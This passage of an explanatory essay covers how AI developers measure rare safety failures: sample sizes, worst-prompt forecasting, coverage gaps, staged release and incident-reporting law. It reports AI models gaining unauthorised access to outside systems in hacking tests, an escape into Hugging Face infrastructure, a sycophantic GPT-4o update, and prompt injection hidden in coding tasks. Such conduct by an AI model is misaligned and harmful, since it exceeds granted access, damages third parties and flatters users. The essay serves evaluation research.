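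The failure rates in these calculations are assumptions, and the eight benchmarks don't all measure the same thing; one counts refusals of harmless requests. Developers' own tests can be much larger. The margin of error on Opus 5's harmful-request score, ±0.16 points, implies at least 14,000 independent responses. But the agent tests in the same system card are small. The computer-use test has 112 tasks, so even with a perfect score, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.7%. The coding test runs 61 malicious requests ten times each, and if *ρ* is 0.5, those 610 runs provide about as much information as 111 independent ones.

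Making the benchmarks larger wouldn't make their prompts more representative. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The real messages came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from what attackers write.

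### Rare catastrophes and deliberate attacks

An average failure rate gives a tactless reply the same weight as a break-in at a real company. It also depends on which cases the evaluator includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. The search found four serious incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

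In a separate hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The two figures cover different models and kinds of incident, so their ratio means little. But a failure that barely affects a company-wide average can happen in about a fifth of runs in one setting.

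Failures can be just as concentrated within a setting. An average failure rate of 0.001% across 100,000 prompts could mean that every prompt causes a failure 0.001% of the time, or that one prompt causes a failure every time and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how bad the worst prompt will be. For each test prompt, they measure the probability *q* that the model gives the harmful response, even if it almost always refuses. They convert *q* into a score, −ln(−ln *q*), and find that the highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

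In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method needs far fewer prompts than the rule of three, but it depends heavily on those ten scores. It also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source, so it can't forecast failures in a language or tool setting that the tests left out.

Attackers can also choose the setting. In the invented example with a *k* of 20, 6% of sessions in the untested languages fail, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate. An attacker who uses only those languages has a 6% chance of success per session and a 95% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts.

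Anthropic reports results for Opus 5 against Gray Swan's automated attacker, which hid malicious instructions in coding tasks and had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts worked when the model reasoned before acting, but at least one attempt worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A detector for hidden instructions reduced these figures to 0.18% and 4 of 40. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know less about their target and risk detection each time they try.

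Even very large tests are inadequate for the rarest catastrophes. Ruling out a failure rate above one in ten million would take about 30 million independent sessions with no failures. Kaur thinks developers should say openly when failure-free results can't settle the question, and name the other evidence they rely on.

A skilled attempt to break the model can provide much more evidence than one fixed prompt. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, that result is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a model failure on a benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. To know how informative a real campaign is, the developer has to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability and estimate how often it would succeed against a safe one. A campaign of a hundred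 prompts, each adapted to the last reply, still counts as one test.

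## How can missing settings be found?

To estimate how much harm untested settings could add, a developer needs a list of those settings and the share of use that falls in each. It already knows which settings it chose to leave out of its evaluations, and it can find others in its usage records. It may learn of the rest only after release.

### Listing what the tests left out

Reports of drug trials usually include a flow chart that starts with everyone the investigators considered. It shows how many people they excluded and why, how many received each treatment, how many dropped out, and how many the final analysis includes. A developer could publish a similar exclusion table for deployment settings. For the invented service whose tests covered 70% of sessions, it might look like this:

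| Setting | Share of sessions | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use | 100% | | |
| Long agent runs in customers' own systems | −6% | Unknown; customers may have tested | No access |
| Other long agent runs | −14% | Not tested | Cost |
| Chat in 40 other languages | −10% | Not tested | No fluent graders |
| Covered by tests | 70% | Tested and reported | |

A long agent run in Telugu could be excluded for two reasons, so the developer removes settings in a fixed order to count each session only once. Rough shares are good enough. The status column shows which settings nobody tested and which have unpublished results. Readers of a system card usually can't tell these apart.

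Developers already have to write down some of this information. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a report at release that lists the model's languages and intended uses, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, requires those who sign it to tell the EU's AI Office how they expect people to use a model and what they have assumed about that use. A developer that meets both requirements has much of the material needed to list the settings its tests left out, though neither requires such a list.

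*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader form of disclosure. An audit card describes who ran an evaluation, what it covered, how it worked, what access and resources the evaluators had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the result. For each of these, the evaluators also give their reasons, assumptions and limitations. The checklist includes which parts of the system the evaluation excluded and which groups of people will use the system. It doesn't include the share of use each exclusion represents, so an exclusion table would still add that information.

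The most useful addition for this purpose may be "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which a result stops applying, such as further training or a new deployment context. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined stated any. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Overall averages ranged from 0.22, for reports from Mistral and DeepSeek, to 1.44, for Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. These reports date from 2023 to early 2025, and current system cards are much longer. The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a bad test that is fully described would score well.

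A published list of untested settings could help attackers, but probably only a little, because they can already try a model in Telugu in a few minutes. To reduce this risk, developers could publish broad categories and give regulators the details. A more serious limit is that an exclusion table contains only the settings somebody thought of.

### Comparing the tests with real use

Usage records can reveal settings the testers overlooked. One way to find them is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell test prompts from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If it does better than guessing on prompts it hasn't seen before, the ones it confidently labels as real show which settings the tests barely cover. Otherwise, the classifier has found no difference between the test prompts and the real ones.

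Suppose the developer uses 10,000 prompts of each kind, and the classifier picks out a group of messages in which people have pasted in a letter from their doctor. The group contains 190 real prompts and 10 test prompts. A prompt in this group has a 95% chance of being real, and

share of real use / share of tests = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

so such messages are 19 times as common in use as in the tests. This is the same ratio that statisticians use to weight cases, but here the developer uses it to decide which tests to write next. If the group contained no test prompts at all, the tests would violate positivity and weighting couldn't help.

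The classifier may also rely on differences that have nothing to do with safety. Real users make typing errors, for example, and a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly from these alone. Somebody therefore has to read the prompts the classifier singles out. It also helps to train it only on features that might matter, such as language, length and attached files.

People's conversations with chatbots are private, which limits who can read them. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) describes a system in which language models read the conversations. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains, one model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see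 these descriptions instead of the conversations. These steps reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it, and *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries.

The first published results from Clio covered Anthropic's free and Pro chat plans. Anthropic later used the same approach for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. Later reports in the series also cover some business traffic from the API. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages also used automated classifiers.

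Protecting privacy this way hides rare settings. With a minimum group size of 50, an analysis of a million conversations can't show any setting that makes up less than 0.005% of them. On a service with ten million conversations a day, such a setting could account for almost 500 of them. A larger sample would reveal the setting, unless only a handful of people use the model that way. The choice of summary can also hide settings. If the system groups conversations by what the user asked for, it may put a calm question about sleeping pills and a desperate one into the same group.

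Log analysis can't cover use that a developer doesn't record or isn't allowed to study, such as use by some business customers. Companies that release open-weight models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, can't see how those models are used on other people's computers. They can monitor public forums and code repositories, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists among its examples of monitoring, but people who post publicly about a model are not a random sample of its users.

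### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statistics can't identify an unseen kind of failure, but it can give an idea of how many there are. The mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known method in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures and sorted them by kind, and 12 are the only one of their kind. If the testers removed each failure in turn, then in 12 of the 200 cases the remaining 199 failures would include none of the same kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is therefore

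failures that are the only one of their kind / all failures = 12/200 = 6%

The same calculation works for settings. A developer could sort 100,000 randomly chosen sessions by language, tools and length. If 3,000 combinations appear only once, about 3% of further sessions will have a combination that isn't in the sample.

Small samples make the estimate rough. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a worst-case limit on the chance that the true unseen share exceeds its average by more than *ε*, which is e^(−*ε*²*n*) for a sample of *n*. With 200 failures, keeping that chance below 5% means allowing for an excess of 12 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. With 30,000 failures, it means allowing for 1 point. Typical errors are smaller than these margins, but 200 failures are too few to tell whether the true figure is 6% or 10%.

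The estimate also depends on how finely the testers sort failures. If they put every false statement into one category, few failures will be the only one of their kind, and the unseen share will look small. The method also assumes independent observations. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports errors when the method is applied to text, probably because words come in clumps. Failures can clump too if testers write 25 variations of each scenario, because a new kind of failure will often show up several times or not at all. This makes the estimate too low. Counting at most one failure per scenario reduces the problem.

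Most importantly, the 6% estimate applies only to more testing of the same sort. If all 200 failures came from English chats, it contains no information about agents or Telugu.

Ecologists use another method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. In AI testing, two teams can look for failures separately. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 kinds, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all kinds, the total is

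40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 kinds, so about 42 remain to be found. Because the overlap is small, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from very roughly 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that the kinds of failure the first team found are no easier for the second team to find than the ones it missed. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious ones. The invented numbers below show what happens when there are really 200 kinds of failure, most of them hard to find.

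| | Kinds that exist | Found by team A | Found by team B | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 60 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| Hard to find | 140 | 10 | 6 | 0.4 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12.4 |

The formula gives 40 × 30 / 12.4, or about 97, less than half the true number. The teams' results look almost the same as before, so the developer couldn't tell from them that the estimate is too low. If both teams tested only in English, the estimate would entirely omit any failures that occur only in other languages.

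The formula can also give too high a total. If one team tests chats and the other tests agents, they will find few of the same settings, which inflates the estimate. For two teams with similar backgrounds and tools, though, the result is best read as a minimum. A developer can make the estimate more informative by hiring a team that speaks different languages or builds different products, and asking both teams to search the same range of settings.

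### Testing rare settings on purpose

Once a developer knows about a rare setting, it can test that setting more than its share of use would justify and correct for this afterwards. Suppose a setting accounts for 1% of sessions and fails 5% of the time, while everything else fails 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.15%

A random sample of 3,000 sessions would include about 30 from the rare setting, with a 21% chance of no failures among them. If the developer instead takes half of the 3,000 from the rare setting, it can expect about 75 failures there and can measure the failure rate in that setting to within about 1.1 percentage points. The margin of error on the overall failure rate grows only from about 0.14 to 0.16 points.

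This works for one rare setting at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Software engineers often deal with this through pairwise testing, in which every pair of options appears together in at least one test. A product with ten optional features has 1,024 possible versions, but six carefully chosen ones are enough to cover all four on-and-off combinations of every pair of features. The developer would still run many prompts on each of the six. Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three features at once, such as memory, email access and a particular system prompt.

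Some researchers measure coverage inside the model instead. Testers of ordinary software check what share of the program's code their tests run. For small neural networks, the equivalent is the share of neurons that the tests activate. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works badly for language models. Many such measures take too much computing power, and most neurons have little to do with safety. Almost any new sentence activates different neurons, so a tester could raise the score with harmless questions about cooking.

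Wei and colleagues start with a small set of known harmful prompts and record the model's internal state for each. They then find the main directions in which these states differ, and score every test prompt on each direction:

score = *v* · (*h* − *μ*)

where *h* is the internal state for the test prompt, *μ* is the average state for the known harmful prompts, and *v* is the direction. A set of tests has good coverage if its scores are spread widely across the directions and their combinations. In experiments on several models, the measure rewarded varied, effective jailbreak prompts and largely ignored duplicates and harmless questions.

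A developer could use this method to drop redundant prompts from a large collection, but it is much less useful for finding missing settings. Its directions come from harms already listed, and a new kind of harm may not lie along any of them. The method also needs access to the model's internal states, which outside testers of closed models rarely have. It measures the variety of harmful requests, so a high score wouldn't show whether the tests included long agent runs or confused users asking innocent questions.

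### Releasing in stages

Some settings arise only when people start using a model, because they invent new uses and connect it to tools the developer has never seen. A developer can limit the damage by giving the model to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists both this and initially withholding a model's weights as examples of safety measures. Withholding the weights matters because a developer can't recall them after people have downloaded them.

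Suppose a service with a million sessions a day gives the new model to a random 1% of users for a week. That produces about 70,000 sessions. A setting that makes up 0.1% of use will appear about 70 times, and if the model fails in that setting 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 97%. For a setting ten times as rare, the chance falls to 30%. The service has to choose the users at random, because people who volunteer to try new models are likely to be experienced users. A week is too short to detect harms such as emotional dependence.

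These methods don't help if nobody is looking for the right harm, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Monitoring therefore needs several sources. The code's examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed.

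When monitoring finds a failure, the developer can turn it into a test, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Replaying the incident shows whether the model would repeat that mistake. To learn how the model behaves in that setting more generally, the developer also has to vary the task, the tools and the wording. Otherwise it may fix one failure and leave similar ones unfixed.

### Reporting incidents, for drugs and for AI

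An incident at one company can reveal a setting that every other company has also missed, but only if the others hear about it. Medicine uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. American drug companies must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious harm that a drug's labelling doesn't mention, even if it affected one patient and the company doubts that the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can also report problems, but many never do, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without problems.

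The FDA's Sentinel system supplies that missing number. Insurers and hospital groups keep the medical records of more than 100 million patients on their own computers. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program, and they send back summary counts. The FDA can then compare how often a problem occurs in people who take a drug and people who don't, without collecting their records in one place.

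The table compares reporting duties for drugs with those for AI in the EU and California, as of the start of December 2026.

| | Drugs in the US | AI in the EU | AI in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Serious, unexpected harm to any patient | "Serious incidents" with the most powerful general-purpose models | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models |
| Deadline | 15 days | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
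| Who receives the report | FDA | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |

The EU deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. Signatories must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, but the EU has postponed the rules for many of these until December 2027 or August 2028, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

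In California, developers and members of the public can file confidential reports through a state website. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary without names, and companies that break the law risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York and Illinois will impose similar reporting duties from the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline.

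The reporting deadlines are strict, but few incidents qualify. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said this did not meet its reporting threshold. The state's definition of a reportable incident covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape so far has clearly met California's standard or the nearly identical one in New York and Illinois.

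OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta point out that the incident caused no death, injury or serious damage to property, and that the Commission's guidance, which covers cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report of another incident, known as RubyGems.

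These thresholds are poorly suited to finding missing settings, though they may suit a regulator that wants to hear about emergencies. When an agent gets into an outside system, the incident reveals as much about the tests if it does no damage as if it causes a disaster. Drug companies must report a single patient's unexpected reaction, but one user's harmful conversation with a chatbot would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California.

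On November 18, California's government recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, also calls for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents.

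Neither set of reporting duties creates a system like Sentinel. AI companies are in some ways better placed to build one, since they already hold detailed logs of failures and ordinary use. A regulator could send every company the same definition of a failure and the same LLM judge, and ask only for counts by language, tool and length of task. Business customers who won't share their conversations might agree to share counts. The judge would have to work equally well on every company's data, which nobody has yet shown.

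### Does this make users bear the risk?

Monitoring after release finds a harm only after it has happened to someone. People in a drug trial consent, and an ethics committee reviews the plan, but users who receive a new model in a staged release often don't know they have it. Some of them are children or people in crisis.

Developers can reply that every release exposes users to untested settings, and that releasing in stages exposes fewer users. This is true, but a staged release reduces harm mainly after the developer has recognised a problem. Suppose a model harms one user in every 10,000 sessions, and the developer needs to see 30 cases to recognise the problem and three more days to withdraw the model. With a million sessions a day, a full release harms 30 people in about seven hours and another 300 during the withdrawal. A release to 1% of users takes a month to harm 30 people, and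 then harms three more during the withdrawal. The total falls from 330 to 33 because fewer people are harmed during those last three days. The first 30 are harmed either way, unless the developer finds the problem sooner through better monitoring or before release through testing.

The reply is therefore convincing only for harms that a developer couldn't reasonably have found beforehand and can still stop or repair. It doesn't justify skipping an easy test in Spanish. It also fails for help with biological weapons, because a single success could be catastrophic. And if a developer protects teenagers and people in crisis by keeping them out of the early stages, the early results won't apply to them. Drug trials have the same problem with patients over 80. A reasonable compromise is to test with simulated users from these groups first, then admit real ones late, in small numbers, and monitor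 them more closely than everyone else.
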